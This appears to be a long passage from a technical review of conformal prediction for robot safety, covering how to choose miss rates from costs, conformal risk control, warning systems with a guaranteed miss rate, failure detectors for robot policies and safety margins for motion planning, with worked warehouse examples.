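The other drawback is larger sets, which for this robot means more false alarms. Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov's scoring model shows how easy this is to overlook. It gives +1 for a correct confident call, −5 for a wrong one and −0.5 for sending a compound to the laboratory. Over 1,000 decisions about rare-class compounds in the brain data, a model forced to answer every time scored −1,496, ordinary prediction sets scored −1,337, and class-conditional sets scored +220. The class-conditional sets stayed ahead at error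 penalties from 1 to 50 and test penalties from 0.2 to 2. But these scores cover only the rare class, so they leave out the common compounds that the larger sets also send to the laboratory. Counting only the people the robot saved would similarly leave out every stop for a pallet.

### Choosing α

Let π be the hazard frequency, the share of encounters that involve a person, and let FPR(α) be the false alarm rate, the share of the other encounters in which "person" enters the set anyway. The average cost of an encounter is then

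π·c_miss·α + (1 − π)·c_FA·FPR(α),

and the best α is the one that makes this sum smallest. Singh and colleagues use the same expression with the measured miss rate in place of α. The substitution is slightly cautious, since class-conditional calibration keeps the average miss rate at or just below α.

The team has to measure FPR(α) on images without people, because no formula gives it. It rises as α falls. In the table below, the false alarm rates are invented, a miss has a loss of 1,000, and a needless stop has a loss of 1.

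| α for persons | False alarm rate | Average cost, persons in 1 of 100 encounters | Average cost, persons in 1 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.02 | 0.12 |
| 5% | 4% | 0.54 | **0.09** |
| 2% | 8% | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 12% | **0.22** | 0.13 |
| 0.5% | 20% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.1% | 45% | 0.46 | 0.45 |

When one encounter in 100 involves a person, the best α in the table is 1 per cent, even though the cost threshold for the same costs is 0.1 per cent. The cost threshold applies to the probability that a single image shows a person, while α is the share of all persons that the robot misses. The two numbers are consistent because, if the scores are calibrated and α could take any value, the images at the edge of the set at the best α would be those with a 0.1 per cent chance of showing a person.

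When people are rarer, the best α rises to 5 per cent. The number of people missed still falls, from 100 to 50 per million encounters, but anyone who walks down the aisle is five times as likely to be missed. Minimising average loss therefore gives people the least protection in the places they seldom go. A team that finds this unacceptable can cap α, whatever value the formula gives.

The team should also choose α on one dataset and compute the final threshold on another. In *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization*, Chen, Zhou and Zhu (2026) tune the shape of their prediction sets to a decision and then recalibrate on independent examples, because using the same data for both steps makes the sets too small.

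### Conformal risk control

Class-conditional calibration treats a miss as all or nothing. But an image may show four workers, of whom the robot finds three, and some hazards are worse than others. Conformal risk control extends the method to errors of different sizes. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start from a setting λ that makes the robot more cautious as it rises, for instance by adding labels to the set. Each calibration image i has a loss L_i(λ), which must never exceed some maximum B and must never increase as λ rises. The method chooses the smallest λ that satisfies

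[L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ)]/(n + 1) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

If the examples are exchangeable, the expected loss on a new image is at most α. So α limits the error rate only if the loss is always 0 or 1.

The new image's loss is unknown, so the term B/(n + 1) treats it as the largest possible loss. If the team knew the actual loss, it could choose the smallest λ at which the average of all n + 1 losses was at most α. The new image is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at that λ would be at most α. The real method uses the largest possible loss instead, so it never picks a smaller λ than this. Since a larger λ can't increase the loss, the expected loss is still at most α.

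Ordinary conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 when the set leaves out the true label and 0 otherwise. For the 19 warehouse images and α = 0.10, the condition becomes (number left out + 1)/20 ≤ 0.10, so the sets can leave out at most one true label. The threshold is again the 18th score, 0.85.

To give people more weight, the team could set the loss at 1 for leaving out a person, 0.001 for leaving out a pallet or cart, and 0 when the set is right. People appear in one encounter in 100, so an average loss of at most 0.0001 keeps the miss rate for people at or below 1 per cent. With 19,999 calibration images, the condition allows a total loss of 0.0001 × 20,000 − 1 = 1, which is equivalent to missing one person, or 1,000 pallets and carts and no people. Class-conditional calibration on the roughly 200 people in those images would also allow one missed person.

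The weights don't reduce the amount of data needed either. B/(n + 1) alone must not exceed α, so the team needs at least 9,999 images, about as many encounters as it takes to find 99 persons. Unlike the class-conditional guarantee, this version also depends on persons staying at 1 per cent of encounters.

Conformal risk control is more useful when the loss has intermediate values. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied it to images of gut polyps, using the share of polyp pixels that the software missed as the loss. They calibrated on 1,000 images with α = 0.10, and the average loss was 0.0987 over 1,000 random splits of the data. For a robot, the loss could be the share of people in view that it misses. But then missing one worker out of ten would give a loss of 0.1, while missing a worker who is alone would give a loss of 1. If the loss were instead the number of people missed, up to a fixed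 maximum, both misses would have the same loss.

Adding false alarms to the loss, so that the method can find the setting with the lowest total loss, breaks the requirement that loss never increases with caution, because a more cautious robot stops for more pallets. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the guarantee can then fail completely, with an expected loss arbitrarily close to B. They restore the guarantee by replacing each loss with the highest value it takes at any more cautious setting, but for this robot the restored guarantee would be useless. At the most cautious setting the robot stops for every pallet, so every pallet would count as a false alarm at every setting, and the method could no longer distinguish a good threshold from a bad one.

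A designer can instead apply the same correction to the average loss over all images. This avoids the worst case for each image, but *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) points out that the guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited data. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof into two steps: a loss that never increases makes the method stable, and stability gives the guarantee. Stability means roughly that adding the new case to the calibration data would not make the chosen setting look worse. A designer who can show stability some other way doesn't need the first step. For a robot that only stops or drives on, it is simpler to leave false alarms out of the loss, put a guaranteed limit on misses, and use measured false alarm rates to choose that limit.

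### Putting the limit on false alarms

Some methods guarantee a limit on false alarms instead of misses. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Limited False Positives* (Fisch, Schuster and colleagues, 2022) limits either the expected number of wrong answers in a set or the probability of exceeding a given number, then tries to include as many right answers as it can. The method was designed with drug screening in mind, where each wrong candidate uses up laboratory money and one good candidate may be enough. *Fast Online Value-Maximizing Prediction Sets with Conformal Cost Control* (Lin, Trivedi and colleagues, 2023) extends this to answers of unequal importance. In its hospital example, metastatic cancer has more than 25 times the weight of diabetes without complications.

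To limit false alarms for a single label, Lin and colleagues take the calibration cases in which the label is absent and find the score that only a share ε of them exceed, with the usual correction for the new case. They then include the label only when its score is above that threshold. The warehouse team could use this method to guarantee that "person" appears in at most 4 per cent of encounters without a person. The calibration data would be easy to get, since 99 in 100 encounters involve no person.

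A single threshold on the person score determines both rates. In the table of invented figures, the miss rate is 5 per cent when the false alarm rate is 4 per cent, and lowering the miss rate to 1 per cent raises the false alarm rate to 12 per cent. The team can guarantee one rate and must accept the other that results. Drug screeners reasonably guarantee the false positive rate, because missing a candidate does them little harm. For a robot among people, a miss is the more harmful error, so the team should guarantee the miss rate. If a warehouse can't work with 12 per cent false alarms, the team needs a better network or sensor, or a third action for the robot, such as slowing down.

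### Should the robot act on sets or on probabilities?

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* that prediction sets are the right form of information for a risk-averse agent, even when the costs are known. Their agent knows the utility of each action under each possible true label. For each case, it states a minimum utility for the outcome. It tries to make these minimums as high as possible on average, while the probability that an outcome falls short of its minimum stays at or below α over all cases.

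They prove that if an agent knows only a prediction set with marginal coverage of at least 1 − α, and α is below 0.5, its best policy against the least favourable data distribution allowed by that guarantee is to choose the action whose worst outcome within the set is least bad. They also show that an agent with full knowledge of the distribution could do no better than to apply this rule to a well-designed set, so for this goal reducing the probabilities to a set loses nothing. In practice the designer has only estimated probabilities. The algorithm they propose still guarantees coverage if the data are exchangeable, but how high the stated utilities are depends on the quality of the estimates.

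In the warehouse, the robot following this rule drives on when the set is {pallet} and stops when it is {pallet, person}, because with a possible person the worst-case loss is 1,000 for driving on and 1 for stopping. It would act the same way if the loss from a miss were 2 or a million, so the designer has to account for the size of that loss when choosing α or constructing the sets.

An agent that wants the highest expected utility should use probabilities. Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge this, citing the result that if forecasts are calibrated, acting as though they were exactly right gives a higher expected utility than any other way of turning forecasts into actions. A prediction set discards information that such an agent needs, since {pallet, person} is the same set whether the probability of a person is 0.18 or 0.005.

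Their experiment with chest X-rays compared acting on calibrated probabilities with acting on prediction sets. The software chose between no action, antibiotics, quarantine and further tests for patients who were healthy or had pneumonia, COVID-19 or a lung opacity. Acting on calibrated probabilities gave the highest average utility, but it meant no action for more than 60 per cent of COVID-19 patients. With α = 0.02, the set-based method cut that share to below 10 per cent and lost less than 5 per cent of average utility.

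Much of this seemingly strong result for sets may come from the utilities. For a patient with COVID-19, the table assigns 0 to no treatment and 8 to testing. For a healthy patient, it assigns 10 to no treatment and 4 to testing. If those were the only two conditions, testing would have the higher expected utility only when the probability of COVID-19 exceeded 6/14, or 43 per cent. An agent that follows such a table will leave many sick patients untreated. If that is unacceptable, the table understates the harm of a missed case and should be corrected first.

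The risk-averse goal also has a serious flaw when hazards are rare. Suppose α is 5 per cent and persons appear in 1 per cent of encounters. A robot that never stops gets the best possible outcome in 99 per cent of encounters, more than the required 95 per cent. It is therefore optimal by this standard, although it drives on towards every person and has an average loss of 10 per encounter, against 0.99 for a robot that always stops. The permitted errors fall on the worst outcomes because leaving those out of the prediction set raises the utility the agent can guarantee. Kiyani and colleagues recognise that marginal guarantees may not be enough and name guarantees for each true label as future work. Without such guarantees, α would at least have to be smaller than the share of encounters that involve a person.

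Utility-directed sets carry a similar risk. In *Utility-Directed Conformal Prediction*, Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues (2024) keep marginal coverage and look for the sets that lead to the lowest loss when acted on. In one version, each label has a penalty, and the set keeps the labels with the highest ratio of probability to penalty. For one skin cancer case, the ordinary method returned nine diagnoses, some benign and some malignant, while theirs returned five from a single malignant group, which is much more useful to a doctor deciding what to do next.

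The method of Cortes-Gomez and colleagues assigns a cost to including each label but none to missing one. If a robot team set the cost of "person" to that of a needless stop, "person" would be one of the first labels dropped from the prediction sets, even though marginal coverage would still meet its target. The method allows any cost function, so the team could instead give "person" a very low cost. This would keep it in more sets but would not guarantee a miss rate.

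For a robot that can only stop or drive on, the choice between sets and probabilities matters less than this dispute suggests, because both apply a threshold to the person score. Class-conditional calibration with α taken from the cost formula seems the better choice, because its limit on missed persons holds even if the network's probabilities are wrong, though the robot may then stop more often than it should. The cost threshold has no such guarantee. If the robot can also slow down or take a wider path, the probabilities become more useful, and the designer can pass them to the planner along with the set.

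### Who sets the cost of an injury

In all of this work, the designer or user supplies the costs, and none of them measures the harm to a person hit by a robot. Singh and colleagues set the cost of a miss at 10 times that of a false alarm and also tried ratios from 5 to 50. Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov call their cost model illustrative. Kiyani and colleagues built their medical utilities with the help of an AI system. Lin and colleagues based their disease weights on figures from the US agency that runs Medicare, which roughly track the expected cost of treatment.

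With the invented false alarm rates above and a person present in one encounter in 100, the best α in the table is 5 per cent if a miss is as bad as 100 needless stops, 1 per cent if it is as bad as 1,000, and 0.1 per cent if it is as bad as 10,000. The company that runs the warehouse pays for needless stops, but the worker in the aisle may be hurt by a miss, which is a good reason not to let the company's engineers decide alone how many needless stops a miss is equal to.

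Some teams will prefer to choose an error rate directly rather than decide how many needless stops are as bad as one injury. They can then run the formula backwards to find the number their choice implies. In the same example, α = 5 per cent is the best choice in the table only if a miss is between about 40 and 130 times as bad as a needless stop. A team that chose 5 per cent because it is the usual figure has therefore treated a collision with a person as roughly as bad as a hundred needless stops.

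## Warning systems with a bounded miss rate

A warning system watches a robot or a driver and sounds an alarm when danger is coming. Once a team has chosen a miss rate, it needs an alarm rule that guarantees that rate from few examples of danger, which are expensive to collect. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives such a rule. The rule applies class-conditional calibration to the unsafe class alone, and a few dozen unsafe examples are enough.

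### The true score and the surrogate score

Their running example is a driver assistance system. Let Z be what will happen over the next few seconds if nobody intervenes. The true safety score f(Z) could be the distance to the nearest car, and the situation is unsafe if this falls below a limit f₀. The system can't compute f(Z) when it has to decide, because Z lies in the future. It has only a forecast Y from a simulator or a neural network, from which it computes a surrogate safety score g(Y), such as the distance to the nearest car in the predicted future. The guarantee is

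P(alarm | f(Z) < f₀) ≥ 1 − α.

Sounding the alarm whenever g(Y) is below f₀ would achieve this only if the forecasts were perfect. In the cases that matter most, the forecast shows a safe gap and the other car then swerves into it. The alarm threshold must therefore allow for how much the forecasts overestimated safety before past dangers. The procedure has four steps.

1. Collect situations for which both the forecast and the outcome are known, and keep only the M that turned out to be unsafe.
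2. Compute the surrogate score of each.
3. For a new situation, count how many of the M scores are lower than its own. Call this number N. (The method breaks ties at random.)
4. Sound the alarm if (N + 1)/(M + 1) ≤ 1 − α.

Suppose the warehouse team has records of 29 times a person ended up too close to the robot, and the largest gap the forecast had predicted in any of them was 2.6 metres. If the rule lets the robot stay silent only when the new predicted gap is larger than all 29, the alarm sounds whenever that gap is 2.6 metres or less.

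If the new situation really is unsafe, and is exchangeable with the M past ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the M + 1 ranks. The rule is silent for the highest α(M + 1) of them, plus at most one more because of rounding. The probability of a miss is therefore at most

α + 1/(M + 1).

To reach a 5 per cent miss rate, the team runs the procedure at α = 0.05 − 1/(M + 1), which is positive only if M is at least 20. Luo and colleagues recommend somewhat more than the minimum, about 1.5/0.05 − 1 = 29 examples, hence their figure of about 30. (One sentence of the paper calls the 5 per cent a "false positive rate", but the derivation concerns misses.) With 29 examples, the alarm stays silent only if the new score is higher than all 29 example scores, which happens in 1 in 30 unsafe situations, or 3.3 per cent.

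The extra term 1/(M + 1) appears because this rule rounds down where the usual conformal threshold rounds up. With the usual rounding, 19 unsafe examples are enough to guarantee a miss rate of at most 5 per cent. With fewer, false alarms are unavoidable, because Luo and colleagues prove that any rule relying only on the order of the surrogate scores has a false alarm rate of at least 1 − (M + 1)α, where α is now the guaranteed miss rate. With 9 unsafe examples and a 5 per cent target, the alarm must sound in at least half of all safe situations.

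A fixed warning system that misses 5 per cent of dangers would still catch all 30 in a set of 30 about one time in five, so thirty examples may seem too few to support any claim about a 5 per cent rate. The conformal guarantee is again only an average over calibration sets. If the 29 examples are independent, about 23 per cent of such sets produce a system that misses more than 5 per cent of dangers.

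Luo and colleagues contrast their method with standard statistical learning, which guarantees a low miss rate for one particular system with high confidence and, by their analysis, needs a number of examples proportional to 1/α². For 5 per cent misses and 95 per cent confidence, their formula gives about 600. This overstates the saving because the formula is a general one. The exact calculation that gave 299 examples of people for a 1 per cent miss rate gives only 59 independent examples for 5 per cent, again with the threshold at the highest of the unsafe scores. A team that can find 30 dangerous situations can often find 59, and the stronger guarantee seems worth the effort.

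### Tests on driving and grasping

Luo and colleagues tested the method on nuScenes, a public collection of 952 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long. An off-the-shelf network, Trajectron++, forecast the movements of other road users. The safety score was a distance adjusted so that an object along the car's direction of travel counted as closer than one equally far to the side. With 50 to 70 unsafe examples for calibration, the miss rate stayed within the bound and the false alarm rate was well below 1 per cent. A larger dataset from Lyft, with about 50 unsafe examples, gave similar results.

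The test was easier than real driving in two ways. First, Luo and colleagues shuffled the scenes before dividing them into calibration and test data, which made the two sets exchangeable by construction. Second, "unsafe" meant only that another road user came within a set distance. About half or more of the 105 calibration scenes must have counted as unsafe, and it is unlikely that all of these were near-crashes.

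The second test was on robotic grasping. A network predicted the probability that a two-fingered gripper would pick up and carry a synthetic object, and this probability served as the surrogate score. A failed grasp counted as unsafe. At α = 0.05 the system missed 5 per cent of failures and gave false alarms on 11 per cent of successful grasps. At α = 0.10 these rates were 10 and 4 per cent.

Luo and colleagues then replaced the network's output with random numbers. As with the random network in the warehouse, the guarantee held but the output was useless, because the false alarm rate rose to between 90 and 95 per cent. A buyer should therefore ask for the false alarm rate as well as the miss rate.

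### What the stricter setting costs

The two grasping results can be compared in money or time. If 10 per cent of grasps fail, 1,000 attempts include 100 failures and 900 successes.

| Setting | Missed failures per 1,000 grasps | False alarms per 1,000 grasps |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.05 | 5 | 99 |
| α = 0.10 | 10 | 36 |

The stricter setting prevents five misses and adds 63 false alarms. It pays if a miss costs more than 63/5 = 12.6 times as much as a false alarm. For any share π of grasps that fail, the cost formula for choosing α gives the condition

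c_miss/c_FA > (0.07/0.05) × (1 − π)/π = 1.4(1 − π)/π.

If only 1 per cent of grasps fail, the ratio has to exceed 139. A false alarm might take an operator a few seconds to check. A dropped carton that the robot can pick up again probably isn't 12.6 times as bad as that, but a broken one that stops the line could easily be. If 10 per cent of grasps fail and a miss is more than about 160 times as bad as a false alarm, checking every grasp is better than using either setting, and the team needs a better network.

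### When danger is rare

Dangerous situations on the road are far rarer than failed grasps in this example. Suppose one situation in 10,000 is dangerous, and a warning system misses 5 per cent of dangers and gives false alarms in 1 per cent of safe situations. In a million situations, the system warns of 95 of the 100 dangers and gives 9,999 false alarms in the 999,900 safe situations. That is about 105 false alarms for each correct one.

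The guarantee holds, but it concerns the probability of an alarm given danger, while a driver who hears the alarm wants to know the probability of danger given an alarm. Lowering the miss rate hardly changes the latter, because even a detector that missed nothing would add only five correct alarms to the 95. Reaching one false alarm for each correct one would require a false alarm rate of about 1 in 10,500 safe situations. NuScenes has fewer than 1,000 scenes, so a false alarm rate "well below 1 per cent" on that data doesn't establish whether a system is close to the required rate.

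The system may still be worth having. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the harm each correct alarm prevents outweighs the 105 false alarms that come with it. But this assumes the driver still brakes for the alarm after a hundred false ones, and how people react to frequent false alarms is a separate question.

### One driver and a fleet

Luo and colleagues point out that their bound applies to each dangerous situation individually and does not limit how misses cluster. Most drivers will face at most one collision, so a driver has little reason to care whether her system's failures are correlated, and a 95 per cent chance of a warning fully describes her protection.

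Suppose the vehicles in a company's large fleet meet 1,000 dangerous situations a year. If misses are independent and occur at a rate of 5 per cent, the company can expect about 50, and almost certainly fewer than 75. But a system with a 5 per cent chance of missing all 1,000 and a 95 per cent chance of missing none would also satisfy the bound. Each driver's risk is the same in both cases, but the company using the second system has a 1-in-20 chance of disaster.

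Luo and colleagues consider correlation between situations, which arises because moments from the same drive resemble each other. A fleet has another source of correlation because all its vehicles use the same threshold. If an unlucky calibration set makes that threshold too low, it is too low in every vehicle. With 29 independent examples, about one calibration set in 21 gives a miss rate above 10 per cent, twice the target, across the whole fleet.

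Luo and colleagues report that the miss rate varied little over 100 random splits of the Lyft data, with a variance below 0.003 at every setting, and they take this as evidence that correlated failures are not a practical worry. But at α = 0.04, the variance of 0.0019 corresponds to a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, which is larger than the 4 per cent miss rate. Some of that spread may come from the limited number of dangerous scenes in each test split, but the result should not reassure a fleet owner. The version with 59 examples and 95 per cent confidence suits a fleet better, because it limits the risk of a bad threshold that every vehicle shares. Neither version prevents misses from clustering when, for example, a snowstorm makes every forecast in a city less accurate.

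### Learning what is unsafe from a person

The method described so far requires a formula for the true safety score, and for many robots nobody can write one. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, give the example of a surgical robot that presses on soft tissue. In their method, a person watches real or simulated runs of the robot and stops any that look unsafe. The state at which the person stops a run becomes an error state.

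For each of the N error states, the method finds the distance to the nearest other error state. It sorts these distances and takes the one in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as a radius. During operation, the robot sounds an alarm whenever its state comes within that radius of any past error state. Feldman and colleagues prove that the guarantee on the miss rate still holds even though the same examples define and calibrate the alarm region, so no data have to be set aside. A refined version subtracts the distance to the nearest safe state, which reduces false alarms.

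A robot checks its state many times during a run, so it matters whether a guarantee covers one check or the whole run. If each check had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm and the checks were independent, 63 per cent of harmless runs with 100 checks would set off the alarm. More checks cannot increase misses, because an alarm at any check is enough to warn of an unsafe run. Feldman and colleagues guarantee that, of the runs a person would have stopped, at most a share α pass without any alarm. The proof uses only the final state of such a run, which resembles the earlier error states and so lies outside the alarm region with probability at most α. A run with no alarm at all has none at its final state, so the same bound applies to missing the whole run. If a share β of all runs becomes unsafe, at most αβ of all runs become unsafe without a warning.

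An alarm in the last instant of a run counts as a success under this guarantee. The time left to react depends on how early the labeller stopped the run, so the labeller should stop it when a collision looks imminent rather than when it happens.

Feldman and colleagues simulated a quadcopter flying among obstacles its controller had no information about, and 52 per cent of flights crashed. They calibrated the warning system on 25 unsafe flights and repeated the experiment 20 times with 500 test flights. The share of flights that crashed without warning stayed within αβ. In another test, one of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights towards a gate and stopped 45 of them. The team used 30 of the stopped flights for calibration, and the average miss rate on the rest was below α.

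The alarm also triggered a backup controller that steered towards the path of an earlier safe flight. At α = 0.10 this cut the crash rate from 52 to 14 per cent over 50 flights. The guarantee covers the warnings but not the backup controller, which presumably failed after some of them, since the bound αβ for unwarned crashes is only 5.2 per cent here.

The calibration data must also contain the kinds of failure the robot will encounter. When all the calibration crashes came from flights that started in one half of the room, the miss rate rose as more test flights started in the other half.

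### Triggering a fallback

A latent world model is a network that compresses camera images into an internal state and predicts how that state will change under planned actions. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, used one to decide when a robot arm should abandon a movement. The arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice, and had to avoid spilling. Before each short sequence of actions, the model estimated the highest probability of a spill during the sequence. If the estimate reached a threshold, the robot switched to a fallback, such as holding still.

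A model that used only the camera badly underestimated the risk of spills, giving a probability below 0.2 to more than half of the action sequences that caused one. Kim and colleagues then used 50 recorded spills and α = 0.12 to compute thresholds of 0.02 for the camera-only model and 0.24 for a model that also had a touch sensor in the gripper. The guarantee limits what share of spill-causing sequences the robot carries out, so it applies to short sequences of actions rather than to single time steps or whole runs.

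With a filled bottle, the robot spilled rice in 14 per cent of 50 trials with either model, close to the 12 per cent target. With an empty bottle, when tilting was harmless, it fell back needlessly in 82 per cent of trials with the camera alone and in 40 per cent with camera and touch. Calibration made the two models about equally safe, but it could not reveal what was inside the bottle, so the cheaper robot without a touch sensor refused most harmless movements.

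In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) also use world models to forecast from images, but they predict a calibrated probability, such as the probability that a racing car will stay on the track over the next frames. This does not bound the miss rate, because someone still has to choose the probability below which the car should stop and then measure how many dangers that threshold misses.

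### Detectors that bound false alarms instead

A manipulation policy is a network that turns camera images and other observations into arm movements. Failure detectors for these policies usually bound the rate of false alarms, not the rate of missed failures. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which was designed to need only successful runs because failures are too varied to collect in full. In one simple task, placing a square on a peg, the square slipped out early or late, landed tilted in several ways, or never left the table.

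At each step, FAIL-Detect computes a score that is meant to rise when the robot's situation stops resembling successful demonstrations. It uses the scores from successful calibration runs to set a threshold that changes over the course of the task. A new successful run's score stays below this threshold throughout with probability at least 1 − α. The chance of a false alarm during a successful run is therefore at most α, but there is no bound on the chance of missing a failure.

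Xu and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs without an alarm. Averaged over the tasks, the best scores were about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on real robots. At a balanced accuracy of 76 per cent, a detector that flagged 5 per cent of successful runs would miss 43 per cent of failures. Xu and colleagues also found many false alarms when conditions changed. With a crumpled towel or one of a new colour, a detector using thresholds from the original conditions sometimes flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones.

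*SAFE* (2025) extends the approach to vision-language-action models, which are policies that follow written instructions and can attempt tasks they were not trained on. A small network computes a failure score from the policy's internal features. It is trained on successful and failed runs, but the threshold comes from successful runs only, so the bound is again on false alarms per run. On new tasks in simulation, the better of its two versions had an area under the ROC curve of 78, where chance is 50. This means that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher peak score than a randomly chosen successful run 78 per cent of the time. The bound is not guaranteed to hold on new tasks, because the calibration runs come from the old ones.

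*SAFE* describes an alarm as a failure declared with nominal confidence 1 − α. This confidence level refers to the share of successful runs that raise no alarm, but it is easily misread as the probability that a flagged run is failing. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs fail, the detector catches all 10, and α is 0.05. Up to about 50 of the 990 successful runs could also set off the alarm, and at that upper limit only about one alarm in six would be correct.

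Newer detectors have mostly kept this design. *FailureSpot* (2026), *SAFECAST* (2026) and *Foresight* (2026) calibrate on successful runs. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) does so with 19 runs per task and α = 0.05, so the threshold is the highest score in any of the 19 runs. The thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states that its monitor, Sentinel, has no formal guarantee of detecting failures. Sentinel combines a detector for erratic movement with one for lack of progress, which the thesis says may increase false alarms. If each detector gave false alarms on 5 per cent of successful runs, the two together could do so on up to 10 per cent.

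Limiting false alarms is reasonable when a failure means a badly folded towel, but a team should bound misses when a failure could injure someone. It may already have the data to do so. For its tests on a real robot arm, *SAFE* used 13 tasks with 30 failed runs each. If a team kept 30 failed runs of a task out of training, it could find the peak score of each run and set a constant threshold at the lowest peak. A new failed run, if exchangeable with those 30, would then have at most a 1-in-31 chance of passing without an alarm. Because *SAFE*'s scores separate failures from successes only loosely, many successful runs would also set off the alarm, but the team would learn how many before deploying the robot.

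## Planning motion around prediction sets

An alarm leaves the next move to a person or a backup controller. A robot can also plan with a prediction set by treating every position in the set as occupied. In the warehouse, the camera software draws a box around a worker, and the robot enlarges the box by a margin computed from calibration data. Every path must stay outside the enlarged box, a condition called a constraint, and a planner searches for the fastest path that meets it. Some robots also have a safety filter, which checks each command before it reaches the motors and replaces any command that would take the robot inside the box.

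### From a detected box to a margin

An object detector returns a rectangle for each object it finds, along with a confidence score. To calibrate a margin, the warehouse team needs images in which someone has drawn the true boxes by hand. It pairs each true box with the detected box for the same object. The nonconformity score is the furthest that the true box sticks out on any side. With coordinates that increase to the right and downwards, that is

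r = max(L̂ − L, R − R̂, T̂ − T, B − B̂),

where L, R, T and B are the left, right, top and bottom edges of the true box and the hats mark the detected edges.

If the 18th smallest of 19 scores is 12 pixels, a detected box enlarged by 12 pixels on each side will contain the whole object at least 90 per cent of the time. The score has to combine the four sides, because separate 90 per cent margins for each side could leave part of the object outside the box up to 40 per cent of the time.

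Twelve pixels may correspond to 5 centimetres for a nearby worker and half a metre for one at the far end of the aisle. The robot's motion is planned in metres, so the team would do better to convert each box to a position on the floor and measure the error there. The margin then also accounts for errors in the estimated distance.

In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) applied conformal prediction to aircraft landing systems that use cameras. They fine-tuned two object detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, on aerial images and measured how reliably the detectors locate a runway at a risk level the user sets. They report that conformal prediction can make runway detection more reliable. They also propose a version of mean average precision, the usual measure of a detector's quality, that accounts for the conformal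 guarantee.

A larger box is the cautious choice for an obstacle but not for a runway. An aircraft that treated the whole enlarged box as runway could land on grass, so it has to treat the margin as uncertainty about where the runway's edges are. A larger box is also cautious for a railway signal read by a train's camera, because the software that identifies the lamp's colour needs the whole signal inside the box.

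The margin can also vary between objects. Kumar and colleagues trained a small network to predict how wide the margin should be from 13 features of each box, including its position, size and confidence score. Calibration then multiplies all the predicted widths by one factor. On three public image collections, this made the intervals around box edges 46 to 54 per cent narrower on average at about 90 per cent coverage. But in training they aimed for 90 per cent coverage of small boxes and only 85 per cent of the largest. An object that looks large is often close to the camera, so a robot team would probably want higher coverage for large boxes than for small ones.

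### Objects with no box

A margin can't help with a worker the detector misses, because there is no box to enlarge. The calibration above doesn't count the missed worker as an error either, because it uses only objects whose true box is matched to a detected box. Suppose the detector finds 90 of 100 people and the enlarged boxes contain 95 per cent of those it finds. The robot then has a correct region for only 85.5 per cent of the people, and the planner treats the floor where the ten missed people are standing as free. Bethell, Gerasimou and Calinescu (2026), in *Learning to Navigate Under Imperfect Perception*, observe that existing approaches to safe navigation assume perfect hazard detection.

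The team can reduce this error by also calibrating the detection threshold. A detector usually proposes many candidate boxes and discards those with a confidence below a threshold, such as 0.5. Lowering the threshold keeps more boxes, so it can't increase the number of people without one. The team can therefore use conformal risk control to choose the threshold. They give each calibration image with people in it a loss of 1 if anyone has no box and 0 otherwise, and pick the highest threshold that keeps the expected loss within the limit.

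The two error rates add up, so a team that wants a total of 5 per cent could allow 2 per cent for images with a person missing and 3 per cent for images in which an enlarged box fails to contain its person. The team should set the detection threshold first and then compute the margin on other images, using the boxes that pass this threshold. Boxes with low confidence are often less accurate, so a margin computed at the old threshold could be too small.

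Lowering the threshold also produces boxes around things that aren't people, and the planner has to go around each one with the full margin. No threshold will recover a person for whom the detector proposes no box. If 3 per cent of the images with people contain such a person, the team can't get the miss rate down to 2 per cent by adjusting the threshold, and it needs a better detector or another sensor.

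### Calibrating on whole rooms

The planner's choice of route determines the angles from which the camera sees each object. If the team calibrates on images from ordinary routes and the robot then swerves around enlarged boxes, the new images may no longer resemble the calibration images. *Perceive With Confidence* (Mei, Dixit and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using whole rooms, rather than single images, as the unit of calibration.

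1. Collect rooms that resemble the ones where the robot will work, with the true position of every obstacle. (They use about 400.)
2. In each room, run the perception software from a fixed set of robot positions.
3. Find the smallest amount by which the reported obstacles have to grow so that, from every one of those positions, they enclose all the real obstacles in view. This is the room's nonconformity score.
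4. Compute the threshold from the scores of all the rooms, and enlarge every reported obstacle by that amount in new rooms.

In symbols, the score of a room is

U = min{q : O_s ⊆ Ô_s(q) for every position s},

where O_s is the space that real obstacles visible from s occupy, and Ô_s(q) is the space the software reports as occupied from s, enlarged by q. Because the score depends on the worst position, the margin is valid along any route through those positions. Only the rooms need to be exchangeable, and the planner has no influence on which room the robot is in.

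This score also accounts for missed objects. If the software misses a chair, the boxes around the other furniture must grow until they cover it, and if there are no other boxes, no margin is large enough. The method therefore has no separate allowance for missed objects, but a few can make the margin very large.

Mei and colleagues also account for the chance that the calibration rooms are unrepresentative. They set the method's error rate below the permitted rate, so that they can be 99 per cent confident of getting the coverage they want from this particular set of rooms. With 400 rooms and a permitted error rate of 0.15, they run the method at about 0.11.

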